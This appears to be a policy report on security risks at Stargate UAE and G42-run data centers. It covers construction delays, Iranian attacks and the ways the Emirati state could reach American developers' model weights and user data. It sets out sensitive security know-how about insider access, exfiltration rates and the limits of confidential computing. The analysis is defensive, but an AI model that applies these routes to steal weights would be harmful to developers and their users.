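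The project missed that target. In September 2026 Khazna said it still planned to start up the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Epoch AI's profile, last updated on November 18, lists the site as under construction with no operating capacity. Epoch AI projects that both buildings will be running in December, based partly on the progress of a similar Khazna data center in Ajman, another emirate. That data center is more than a year late. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of Stargate UAE is a year old, so the buildings could be further ahead or behind than it estimates.

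In a speech on May 8, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba announced that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced chips and that more were on the way (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He was talking about the campus at the time, but did not say how many chips had arrived or which building they were for. The first two buildings were not yet running, so G42 may have stored the chips or installed them somewhere else in the meantime.

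Official Emirati sources give different figures for how much capacity will open in 2026. In the same speech, Al Otaiba said that the first 200 megawatts of the campus would come online "very soon." Four weeks later, the UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy repeats that figure on its page about the AI partnership, and the trade magazine Gulf Construction described the 500 megawatts as the campus's first phase.

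The right figure for Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts. G42, Khazna and OpenAI have all used it, and Khazna was still using it three months after the embassy published its figure of 500 megawatts. The embassy's figure covers the whole campus and has no breakdown. For it to be correct, the campus would need another 300 megawatts for other tenants by the end of December, or about three more buildings the size of the first two. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of these buildings in November 2025, and it estimates that the first two will have taken 18 months to build.

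The embassy's 500-megawatt figure may include data centers outside the Abu Dhabi campus. Khazna is building Stargate's first 200 megawatts, Microsoft's 200-megawatt expansion and the 100-megawatt site in Ajman, which add up to 500. This is only a guess, since the embassy places all 500 megawatts on the campus and the Ajman site might be part of Microsoft's expansion.

Completing the full gigawatt will take longer. In October 2025 Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said the company aimed to finish all five phases within three years. Epoch AI's central estimate is January 2028, based on the assumption that eight more buildings would go up in quick succession at the same site. The war with Iran has made that less likely.

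### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

When the war began, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March 2026 these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran later said it had aimed missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images in July showed damage to both. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September, according to Reuters.

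In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that they might also attack Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public until then. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran had also attacked. OpenAI's servers there would be close to one of Iran's main targets in this war, although being near American forces may have seemed reassuring in 2025.

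Emirati officials started reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. On September 11, Reuters reported that they were quietly redesigning the five-gigawatt campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said the single 10-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centers underground, and might build those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are mostly in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

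Three of the sources said that officials were also adding drone and missile interceptors and signal-jamming equipment as part of the redesign. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. These measures would protect the site from Iranian attacks, but they would probably also bring Emirati soldiers closer to the servers.

Two of Reuters' sources said the first phase at Al Dhafra would probably go ahead with extra protection against air attack. It is unclear whether they meant only the first 200 megawatts or the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. G42 told Reuters that work was proceeding as planned, but that it was continuously reviewing "the project's specifics" for security and resilience. G42's statement is compatible with a redesign. Al Otaiba had said in May that the UAE was reviewing its data centers and would "harden what needs hardening."

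Spreading the campus out would affect how it could be used and secured, as well as its vulnerability to missiles. Companies can train a large model across several sites, but it is easier when all the chips are close together because they constantly have to exchange results. Smaller, scattered sites would therefore be better suited to running models. Each extra site that runs a model also needs its own copy of the weights, guards and technicians. A developer would have more places to protect, and its American staff might be spread more thinly.

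Reuters could not find out how close officials were to approving a new plan, or how much the plan would raise costs and delay construction. The choice of tenants also seems undecided. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become "high-tech real estate without servers." Khazna said it had seen no drop in customer demand or confidence.

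OpenAI's commitment is a little less clear than it was in 2025. The company has cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects, and Bloomberg reported that the Emirati campus had apparently stopped using the name for its first phase too. Dropping the name could be only a change of branding. OpenAI told both news agencies that it was making good progress in the UAE. If OpenAI took less capacity than planned, G42 could look for other customers or, if it owns the chips, use them itself.

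## How could the Emirati state reach a developer's models or data through the partner?

G42 gives the Emirati state a way to seek a developer's models and data without the developer finding out. How much the state could get depends mainly on who runs the servers. If G42 runs them, its engineers may be able to copy a model. G42 would struggle to do that if an American company runs them, but it can still let people into the data center and hand over its own records. There is no public evidence that the state has obtained an American AI developer's weights or user data through G42.

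### Orders from the owner

Sheikh Tahnoon could order G42's help in a single conversation with one of its managers, and the developer would see no sign of it. At an American-owned data center, he would have to ask the owner, whose executives could warn the developer.

An order from Tahnoon would give the state access to whatever G42 could reach. At a cluster that G42 runs, that could include model weights and users' questions. At a Microsoft site it would include much less, because G42's staff don't have administrator accounts there.

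Microsoft has some chance of finding out afterwards. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a joint compliance committee that Microsoft and G42 created under their assurance agreement and that is supposed to meet every quarter. The committee might well spot a customer that G42 should have turned away, but it would probably miss a single secret order from the state unless a G42 employee reported it. OpenAI has no known equivalent at Stargate UAE.

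### Staff and contractors

A large data center needs guards, electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers, some of whom work for outside contractors. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists insiders among the main threats to such sites, along with foreign intelligence services. A guard could help the state by letting someone in or describing the security, but an engineer who administers the servers could do far more damage.

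The state could pressure workers at any data center in the country. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners who need the government's permission to stay, and Microsoft's team there includes people of 40 nationalities. If an official threatened to cancel an engineer's residence permit, the developer would probably not know unless the engineer reported it.

It matters who receives that report. An engineer at an American company can tell a head office in another country, and that office can move the engineer abroad and warn the developer. A technician at Khazna would be reporting the request to a company in Tahnoon's group, and Tahnoon might have approved it. The group also hires the technicians, so the state could place its own people in those jobs instead of recruiting another company's employees.

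### Doors, power and network connections

Chavez describes Microsoft's part of the shared sites as an enclave, where Microsoft runs its cloud inside data centers that G42 owns and operates. Khazna probably controls the outer doors, but the tenant can put its own locks and cameras around its servers.

State officers who got through the building's outer doors would be close to the model, but they would still have to get past the developer's locks and encryption. A developer with cameras in its own area should notice someone near its servers, but it is less likely to notice a visitor in the parts of the building that only Khazna, the landlord, watches. Khazna also keeps the record of who entered, so the developer may be relying on Khazna to report a visit that Khazna allowed.

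G42 adds much less to the risk of a power cut. State-controlled companies probably supply the electricity to any large data center in Abu Dhabi, and they could cut power to an American-owned building just as easily. The developer would notice at once, so the state could use a power cut as a threat but would learn nothing from it.

The network exposure is also largely the same whoever owns the building. Data leaving the building has to travel over cables that Emirati telecommunications companies run, including the state-owned e&. Encryption hides the content, but the carriers can still see how much data is moving and roughly where it is going.

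### A request that the developer never sees

The state could also ask for information through legal channels. Brookings points out that host governments may have powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit American interests. If an Emirati authority sent Microsoft such an order, the company would at least know about it and could contest it, try to narrow it or, if the law allowed, tell the customer. US law also restricts what American cloud companies may give to foreign governments.

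If the authority sent the order to G42, Microsoft and the developer might never hear of it. G42 could hand over visitor logs, customer contracts, billing records and technical support requests. It might also hold the text of users' conversations on clusters it runs.

A developer could not rely on Emirati privacy law to keep the state from reaching its models or data. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the Gulf governments can "override legislation overnight" when they consider it necessary. An American-owned site would have the same problem, but the company would know that the law had changed and could stop storing the data there.

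More sensitive work is moving within reach of such orders. The National (2025) reported that Microsoft would begin processing requests to Copilot, its AI assistant, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi for qualified organizations, to keep their information under local jurisdiction. Banks and ministries often want this because it reduces their exposure to foreign governments. The Emirati state's ability to demand locally processed data poses little risk to a ministry, but it could seriously harm a foreign company negotiating with that ministry.

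### What G42 learns as a reseller

G42 resells Microsoft's services to its own customers. A reseller signs the contracts, sends the bills and often provides first-line support, so it knows who is using the service and roughly how much. An intelligence service with access to these records could see which companies and organizations in the country depend on American AI and when their use suddenly changes. The developer would see nothing unusual, because G42 collects the information as a normal part of its business. If Microsoft sold the service directly, it would hold these records instead.

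The customer checks in the assurance agreement are a safeguard against China, but they also make these records more detailed, because G42, Tahnoon's company, has to find out who is behind each buyer. According to Chavez, G42 and its affiliates also promised to screen the companies they deal with against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American lists of restricted people and companies.

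Whether G42 can also read what customers type depends on the product. If their requests go straight to Microsoft's servers, G42 may see only the bill. If the requests pass through software or machines that G42 runs, it may be able to see the text.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI, G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data on computing infrastructure that G42 provides in the UAE, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*. The crown prince attended the signing. ADNOC will first use the system to plan the development of oil and gas fields, and says this planning could take hours instead of months.

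The state owns ADNOC, so reading the company's data would give it little that it could not already get. OpenAI has more reason to worry about its weights. It is unclear who will administer the servers or whether they are part of Stargate UAE. If the models run on servers that G42 administers, OpenAI's weights will be on machines that G42 controls.

### Pressure through land, electricity and capital

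The state could also press a developer to agree to some form of access. For example, it might hold up a building permit or a grid connection while asking the developer to keep its logs in the country or let officials inspect the site. The developer would know about the pressure, but its users and the US government might not, because the developer and the state could describe the result as an ordinary contract.

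Brookings warns that host states could gain this kind of leverage over American companies, which would find it hard to escape because moving a data center is expensive. In most countries, a developer's landlord, electricity supplier and investors want different things, which gives the developer some room to negotiate, but in Abu Dhabi all three may answer to the ruling family.

OpenAI is closest to this position. It signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November covering energy, investment and government services. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds from the region were also discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. Nothing suggests that anyone has asked for access to OpenAI's models in return. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to accuse G42 of a security breach while asking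 Abu Dhabi's funds for money.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested in 2025 that in a serious dispute, Gulf governments might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. A seizure would be obvious, and a developer that could still reach its servers would have a chance to delete its weights. If G42 already owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it would not need to seize them.

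### Soldiers at protected sites

The air defenses planned since Iran's attacks could also give the state physical access, because they would bring soldiers to the site. The developer would see the soldiers arrive but might have little say over where they went, especially during an attack, when it might have to evacuate its own staff and leave the soldiers in charge of the building.

If commercial models ran in the proposed mountain sites alongside military data, the armed forces would probably set the security rules. A developer might then find it hard to insist on its own guards or cameras, or to get an American inspector in at short notice.

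Most of this would also apply to an American-owned data center, because it would need the same protection from missiles. But an independent owner could negotiate limits on the armed forces' access. At a G42 site, the owner's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the developer would have to negotiate those limits itself.

### Comparing four arrangements

A developer can choose among several ways of serving Emirati customers. The table compares them by the state's likely access.

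| Arrangement | Examples | How the state might reach the weights | How it might reach user data | What the partner adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer serves the model from abroad | Probably Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | No copy in the UAE | From the reseller or the customers themselves | Customer records, if it resells the service |
| The developer owns and runs a site in the UAE | None confirmed | By force, through an insider or by ordering the developer to help | The same ways | Nothing |
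| An American company operates servers in the partner's building | Microsoft's sites in Khazna buildings; Stargate UAE | The same ways, with the landlord's help | From the operator, or from the partner's records | Easier entry, control of entry records and unseen requests |
| The partner owns and runs the chips | G42's own clusters | Possibly from the partner's administrators | Possibly from the partner's administrators | All of the above, plus control of the machines |

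The risk probably rises most when G42 takes over running the machines. While Microsoft or OpenAI runs them, the state needs an American employee's help, a break-in or a software flaw to copy a model. When G42's engineers run the machines, their jobs may give them the access needed to copy one.

Stargate UAE is like Microsoft's sites in that Americans will run it, but it is somewhat more exposed because G42 probably owns the chips. An owner normally has some say over repairs and replacements, and gets the hardware back at the end of the lease. Just Security expected US officials to be especially worried if G42 owned the whole cluster and rented it to American companies. It was also unclear in 2025 what part G42 would play in managing chips owned by others.

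As Chavez reads the public evidence, the assurance agreement applies only to the parts of G42's data centers where Microsoft operates Azure. It appears to exclude G42's projects on other companies' technology and some that use Microsoft's technology but that Microsoft does not run, even though the risk is greatest there. A developer that put its model on one of G42's own clusters would therefore need its own contract with G42.

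Serving the model from abroad is by far the safest choice for the weights, but the developer would lose customers that need their data processed in the UAE. It also does little to protect users from a reseller that can read their requests.

### An illustration: three checks and one boss

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an intelligence officer enters a server room in a G42 building. Three employees might catch this: the guard who logs visitors, the technician who reviews the camera footage and the compliance officer who reports incidents to the tenant. Suppose each misses one breach in ten.

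If each of the three has a one-in-ten chance of missing the breach and they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But they may all answer to the same person, who can tell them to ignore the visitor. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and the three protect the developer no better than one would.

The truth would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose that half of each employee's misses come from an order that covers all three, and the other half are ordinary mistakes. About one breach in twenty would then get past all three. Nearly all of that risk comes from the order, because all three rarely make an ordinary mistake at once.

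If the three always fail together, adding a fourth G42 employee who takes the same orders would not help, but adding someone outside G42 could, such as an OpenAI employee in the United States watching a separate camera. If that person also missed one breach in ten, but independently of the others, the chance that everyone misses a breach would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Employees of an American operator also share a boss and could fail together, but that boss is not the one who might want to take the model for the Emirati state. The danger in this example is therefore greatest at G42's own clusters and in the parts of American-run sites that only Khazna watches.

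### How a powerful partner could make a site safer

Tahnoon's power could also protect a developer. Data centers in the UAE now need air defenses, backup power and early warning of attacks, and a national security adviser can arrange these more easily than an American company. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that strengthening such sites was "vitally necessary." G42 can probably also get the security services to help vet its workers and look for Chinese or Iranian spies.

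His position may also protect developers from the rest of the Emirati government. A police commander or a ministry might pressure an American company with few connections in Abu Dhabi, but would hesitate to search a building that belonged to the president's brother's group.

There is some evidence that the existing sites are well protected against outsiders. Georgia Adamson, a CSIS researcher who had visited one of the UAE's data centers, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that its security controls were robust "in many ways" and that many of the data centers barred Chinese nationals from entering. But a visitor cannot learn how the staff would respond if the owner asked for access.

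G42 also has more to lose than an ordinary landlord, because a theft could end its access to American partners and chips. This risk discourages Tahnoon from ordering a theft and gives him a strong reason to prevent others from committing one.

This is a good argument for a developer mainly worried about Iran, China or corrupt local officials. It is much weaker if the worry is an order from Tahnoon or the president, because the people who protect the site would carry it out. G42 probably makes unauthorized access rarer but also makes it easier to hide access that the leadership has approved.

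### Developers with no contract with G42

A developer can be exposed to G42 without dealing with it, because Microsoft offers other companies' models to Emirati customers. Anthropic has no known contract with G42, but Microsoft's 2025 statement about offering Anthropic's models on its chips in the UAE suggested that copies of Claude's weights might be there.

More recent documents suggest this is less likely, at least for Anthropic's most powerful models. In June 2026, Microsoft told customers they could set up Claude in only two of its cloud regions, in the eastern United States and Sweden. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to using Claude on Microsoft's AI platform, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can now run on Microsoft's infrastructure. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, even when customers buy them through Microsoft.

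Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* also lists no Middle Eastern region where customers can keep their processing. So Microsoft's Emirati data centers probably do not hold Fable or Mythos.

It is harder to tell where the smaller models run. Customers outside the United States generally use a "global" option, which sends each request wherever there is spare capacity. According to an answer on a help forum run by Microsoft, these requests may go to any geography where the model is available. It is not publicly clear whether that includes the UAE for Claude. Microsoft's 2025 statement may have referred to applications that ran on its Emirati chips and sent requests to Claude in another country.

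OpenAI's models are more likely to be in the UAE already. In another forum answer, Microsoft (2025) told a customer that OpenAI's models were designed to run inside the UAE North data center if the customer reserved capacity for them in that cloud region. Running them there requires their weights, so some of OpenAI's weights were probably in the country about a year before Stargate UAE was due to open. If Microsoft rents that data center from Khazna, G42's group was already the landlord of the building where those models were designed to run.

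Anthropic operates the Claude service even on Microsoft's machines, and keeps billing data, account identifiers and safety-filter scores on its own systems. If someone broke into one of these sites, a developer in Anthropic's position could therefore notice an account behaving strangely, but probably not someone tampering with a server.

A developer like this can still decide which countries its weights may enter. Anthropic, whatever its reasons, has kept Fable and Mythos off Microsoft's machines, which probably protects them better than any promise G42 could make to Microsoft.

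Emirati users gain less from this. If a company in Dubai buys Claude through a local reseller, the reseller still knows who the customer is and may be able to read the company's questions before they leave the country.

### What outside experts say about building abroad

Experts on AI data centers abroad have mostly worried about theft by China, but their arguments also apply to theft by the host state. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the American think tank RAND, told the news site Transformer in late 2024 that it would be "significantly harder" for developers to secure model weights if they built abroad. Another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, told the site this was partly because American intelligence agencies would be less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

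Pilz was talking about China stealing models that companies had trained abroad, but his reason is even stronger when the suspect is the host state. After a break-in in Abu Dhabi, American investigators would normally ask the Emirati security services for help, but they could hardly trust that help if those services might have been responsible.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that the United States should keep the training of the most advanced models at home and in its closest allies, and give other partners less powerful computing. Egan still supports building data centers with the UAE, provided that there are safeguards and the UAE does not overtake the United States in computing power.

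Egan's approach would keep unfinished models and training methods out of the UAE, but it would protect finished models less. A developer that trains its best model in Texas and runs it in Abu Dhabi still has to send a copy of the weights there, and a stolen copy is as useful as the original.

Chavez pays more attention to who runs the data center. In the CSET report, Chavez warns that a host country's sovereignty over buildings and equipment may eventually override American influence, whatever the companies intended. Chavez also argues that American companies find it harder to identify risks when they are further from the systems' daily operation. Chavez nonetheless supports the Gulf partnerships, judging that some leakage is unavoidable and that leaving the market to China would be worse.

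Brookings takes a similar view in its August 2026 paper. It considers foreign data centers acceptable in some cases, and asks which models and tasks companies should put in which countries, and on what conditions. It says the danger depends partly on whether an American cloud company or a foreign one operates the site. The paper begins a nine-month project, so it does not yet estimate how likely each threat is. Google's charitable arm helps fund the project, and Google has been in talks about using the Abu Dhabi campus.

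For a developer that has already decided to enter the UAE, the most useful of these tests is who operates the site. Mahmood's warning applies equally to every data center in Abu Dhabi, and Egan's distinction would put a Microsoft site and a G42 cluster in the same category if they ran the same finished model. But the state might only need to ask G42's engineers for access to the G42 cluster, whereas it would need to get past Microsoft's engineers at the Microsoft site.

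## Which safeguards would stop the Emirati state, and which stop only China?

Most of the safeguards that G42 and the two governments have described would make it harder for China to get American chips or models through Abu Dhabi. They offer less protection against the Emirati state, because G42 runs most of them and the UAE government helps supervise them. A developer can protect itself better with measures it controls from abroad, such as holding the keys that unlock its model, but these are weaker if the state can reach the machines without anyone outside noticing.

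### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42's main safeguard is the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of controls for the parts of its data centers that hold American chips. In February 2026, G42 listed the RTE's main elements: limits on who can enter the rooms and log in to the machines, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the regulated equipment. G42 said these controls followed the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures for its own computer systems. The catalog ranges from basic measures to very demanding ones, and G42 has not published a list of those it chose.

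In October 2025, Semafor described G42's data centers more concretely. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. The servers are physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, which makes it harder for a hacker who breaks into a cooling controller to reach a model. G42 also monitors changes in computing load, which might show that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

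These controls would help against a Chinese spy, a criminal gang or an Emirati official acting without permission. They would do little if Sheikh Tahnoon had approved a visit, because the guards and the people who keep the entry log work for his company. Screening would not help much either, since the screeners are probably looking for people loyal to other countries.

The UAE has promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments" (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The ambassador did not name the auditors or say who would choose them, and the results of any audits are not public. If the Emirati leadership had ordered a theft, the Emirati officials responsible for oversight would have no reason to report it.

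American approval gives the RTE some credibility. In a press release carried by Medianet (2025), G42 said the RTE had approval under BIS guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department called it "already operational" after a March 2026 meeting with Emirati officials. But American officials were judging whether G42 could meet export conditions, and the known conditions did not cover Emirati officials. Now that G42 can import chips without a license, it maintains the RTE partly by choice, though it has good reason to until its exemption ends.

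Other G42 companies do security work that an outsider could have done. Khazna is setting up a central command center for its buildings with technology from Presight, another G42 company, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight AI powers Khazna's unified command centre*. G42 also owns CPX, which has more than 600 experts and sells cyber and physical security. It is unclear whether CPX guards any of the data centers that hold American models.

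G42 designed its security both to reassure Washington and to keep foreign governments out. Semafor traces the design partly to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets investigators demand data from American technology companies even when the data is stored abroad. The UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control over its own data.

G42's security work for the Emirati state is growing too. In September 2026, its subsidiary Core42 agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). Core42 will need engineers whom the Emirati security services trust, and some of them may also work on clusters that hold American models, even if those models never share machines with Emirati secrets.

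### The Common Operating Picture

In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build a Common Operating Picture (COP), which would show American partners where its regulated chips are and who is using them. The next day Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Helberg described it as a voluntary pilot.

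It is hard to tell how much of the COP exists. In the spring the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy now says that G42 is "piloting" the system, but describes the tracking as if it already covered every workload. Neither has said how many chips are in the pilot or which American partners can see the data. G42 used the phrase "common operating picture" earlier, in its November 2025 release, apparently to mean cooperation between the two governments in general.

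G42 has not explained how it will verify the location of its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one possible method. Servers in known places send messages to a chip and time its replies, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a message reaches the chip from a server in Abu Dhabi and the reply gets back within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometers away.

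Passing a location check would be good evidence that a chip was not in China, unless someone had extracted its key and put it in another machine. It would not show who was using the chip or had physical access to it. The check offers almost no protection against the Emirati state, because the chips are supposed to be in the UAE.

G42 also plans to track the work on its clusters token by token. A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Counting tokens shows how much each customer is using. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody changed the records, but not that G42 recorded everything.

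Even complete records might miss a theft, because somebody can copy a model's weights from storage without running the model, which might not produce any tokens. If an Emirati agency later ran the stolen model on G42's chips, the COP might show only an approved customer using them normally, since BIS now allows Emirati agencies to receive such chips. The embassy says the system will check for users who violate American or Emirati law, but an official acting on a government order might not be breaking Emirati law.

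The biggest weakness is that G42 would be reporting on itself, because it owns the clusters and would run the software that collects the data. TNW wrote that G42 had "volunteered to be watched," but American officials would depend on equipment that G42 controls. They could test the data by visiting without notice and counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that such inspections can be done with existing technology as long as inspectors are allowed in.

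Like G42's customer checks, detailed tracking would give the Emirati security services better records to request. G42 could reduce this risk by keeping customers' text out of the tracking system and deleting detailed records quickly, but it has not said whether it will.

### Microsoft's "vault within a vault"

The separate locked area that Brad Smith described in 2024 would be a more physical protection. Free Malaysia Today described it as one of several options, and Microsoft is not known to have built it in the UAE.

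How much such a vault would help depends on who controls the inner door. If Khazna's guards have a key, the vault adds another lock but no independent check on Khazna. If only Microsoft's staff can open the door, and its alarm goes straight to Microsoft in the United States, Khazna cannot let anyone in without Microsoft knowing. Microsoft would also have to escort Khazna's technicians when they repair the power or cooling.

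A vault could not stop soldiers from breaking in, but Microsoft would know about the break-in and might have time to shut down the servers or withdraw the keys to the model. The state would have to weigh the value of the model against a public dispute with Microsoft and the US government. The vault would not protect against theft over the network or a Microsoft employee who agreed to help.

### Confidential computing

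Developers have long been able to encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit to Abu Dhabi. In 2024, however, Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a chip was using them, and estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. *Confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to keep data and weights encrypted in memory while a model runs, is now feasible for AI models.

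The developer sends the weights to the data center in encrypted form but keeps the key abroad. Before releasing the key, the developer asks the machine for an *attestation*, a signed report that identifies its hardware and the software running on it. If the report matches what the developer expects, the developer sends the key to a protected area of the machine. The weights become readable only inside that area, so an administrator who looks at the machine's memory sees encrypted data.

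*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia and Intel hardware now protects weights and users' text in memory and on the connections between chips. This protection need not slow processing much. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance in *Confidential AI Solutions*, although a customer's results will depend on the model and setup.

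Large models need many chips working together, so protecting each chip separately isn't enough. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks extend the protection across 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. They were due to go on sale in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The GB300 racks that analysts expected at Stargate UAE belong to the earlier Blackwell generation and use Nvidia's own processors instead of Intel's. OpenAI may therefore get less complete protection in the first buildings than newer racks could provide.

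Confidential computing lets a developer run a private model on hardware that belongs to someone else. This suits OpenAI well, because G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this use but warns of a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. For example, the industry still has no common standard for attestation, and most work so far has covered running models rather than training them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI will use confidential computing in Abu Dhabi.

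The protection is weaker against someone with physical control of the machine. *C8s* (2026), a proposal for a confidential computing system, treats the cloud company's administrators as untrusted but assumes that whoever houses the hardware will not tamper with it. The paper acknowledges that current designs are vulnerable to attackers with physical access. In many countries, a developer could reasonably trust the data center operator not to tamper with the hardware, but Khazna's ties to the Emirati state make that harder in Abu Dhabi.

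Confidential computing would still make theft much harder. Without it, a G42 administrator might be able to copy a model during an ordinary working day. With it, the state would probably need specialists to work on the hardware itself, and the developer would have a better chance of noticing them if it had its own cameras or staff in the room.

Engineers are also working on hardware that resists tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected interference. In 2024 they estimated that one version of the technology could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights among the industry's ten most important security projects, so they did not regard the problem as solved.

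### Limits on outbound traffic

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the data center. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun doing this for the systems that hold its model weights. The limit works because a model's weights are a far larger file than the answers it produces.

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Someone could copy it out of the building in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. At one megabit a second, the copy would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The developer would then have six months to notice, and may have replaced the model with a better one by the end of that time.

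A connection of one megabit a second could carry 500 text answers at once, if the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user and each token takes five bytes. Each answer would then use 2,000 bits a second. Images and video would need much more.

A cluster the size of Stargate UAE would need a far higher limit. Sending a million answers at once would take two gigabits a second, and at that speed someone could copy out the two-terabyte file in a little over two hours. A single limit for the whole site would therefore not be enough.

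Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting small groups of chips instead, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. They propose this mainly to stop the groups from joining a large training run, but it would also slow down a theft from any one group. The developer would still have to monitor total outgoing traffic, because somebody who controlled many groups could take a different part of the model from each. The developer could leave incoming traffic unrestricted to keep delivering new models quickly.

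The limit also depends on who runs the network. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will probably run it, so they could set the limit and receive an alarm if traffic rose. On one of G42's own clusters, G42's engineers could raise the limit or connect another cable.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. To prevent that, the developer would have to block unapproved storage devices, search people leaving the server room and destroy old drives on site. If Khazna's guards did the searching, a thief with Khazna's help could carry out a drive and avoid the 185-day wait.

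### What defense against a capable state requires

RAND set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
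| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For level 4, RAND imagined an attack by about 100 skilled people with a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover and access to communications networks. The UAE may not have one of the world's best hacking services, but on its own territory it already has the legal cover and the networks, and through G42 it may also control the building. A developer should probably aim for at least level 4 there, and for level 5 if it thinks the UAE's leadership might make its model a top-priority target.

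Level 5 would require many of the measures above at once, including hardware protection, very tight limits on outbound traffic and strict control of everyone who comes near the weights. RAND expected this to take years and require help from national security agencies.

It is hard to say exactly where developers stand in 2026 because, as Gekker and colleagues write, regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with security frameworks, including RAND's. Their list of unfinished work includes confidential computing, better background checks and tougher tests by expert hackers, which suggests that the industry is well short of level 5. They also argue that no single company can handle threats from states. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from their recommendations, but RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind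 of bias.

The Emirati sites are unlikely to be far ahead of the rest of the industry in security. CSIS heard in 2024 that the data center shared by G42 and Microsoft had ordinary commercial security, which would probably fall below level 4, although both companies may have improved it since then.

### Sorting the safeguards

The table sorts the main safeguards by the adversary each is best suited to stop. "Any outsider" includes Chinese spies, criminals and Emirati officials acting without their leaders' approval. The last column applies if those leaders ordered the theft themselves.

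| Safeguard | Who runs it | Who checks it | Best suited to stopping | If the Emirati leadership wants the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 2024 license conditions | Microsoft | BIS, while they applied | China | Little protection |
| Remaining export rules | Exporters and chip owners | BIS | China | Little protection, since Emirati agencies may receive chips |
| Assurance agreement | Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | China | Possible penalty for G42, none for the state |
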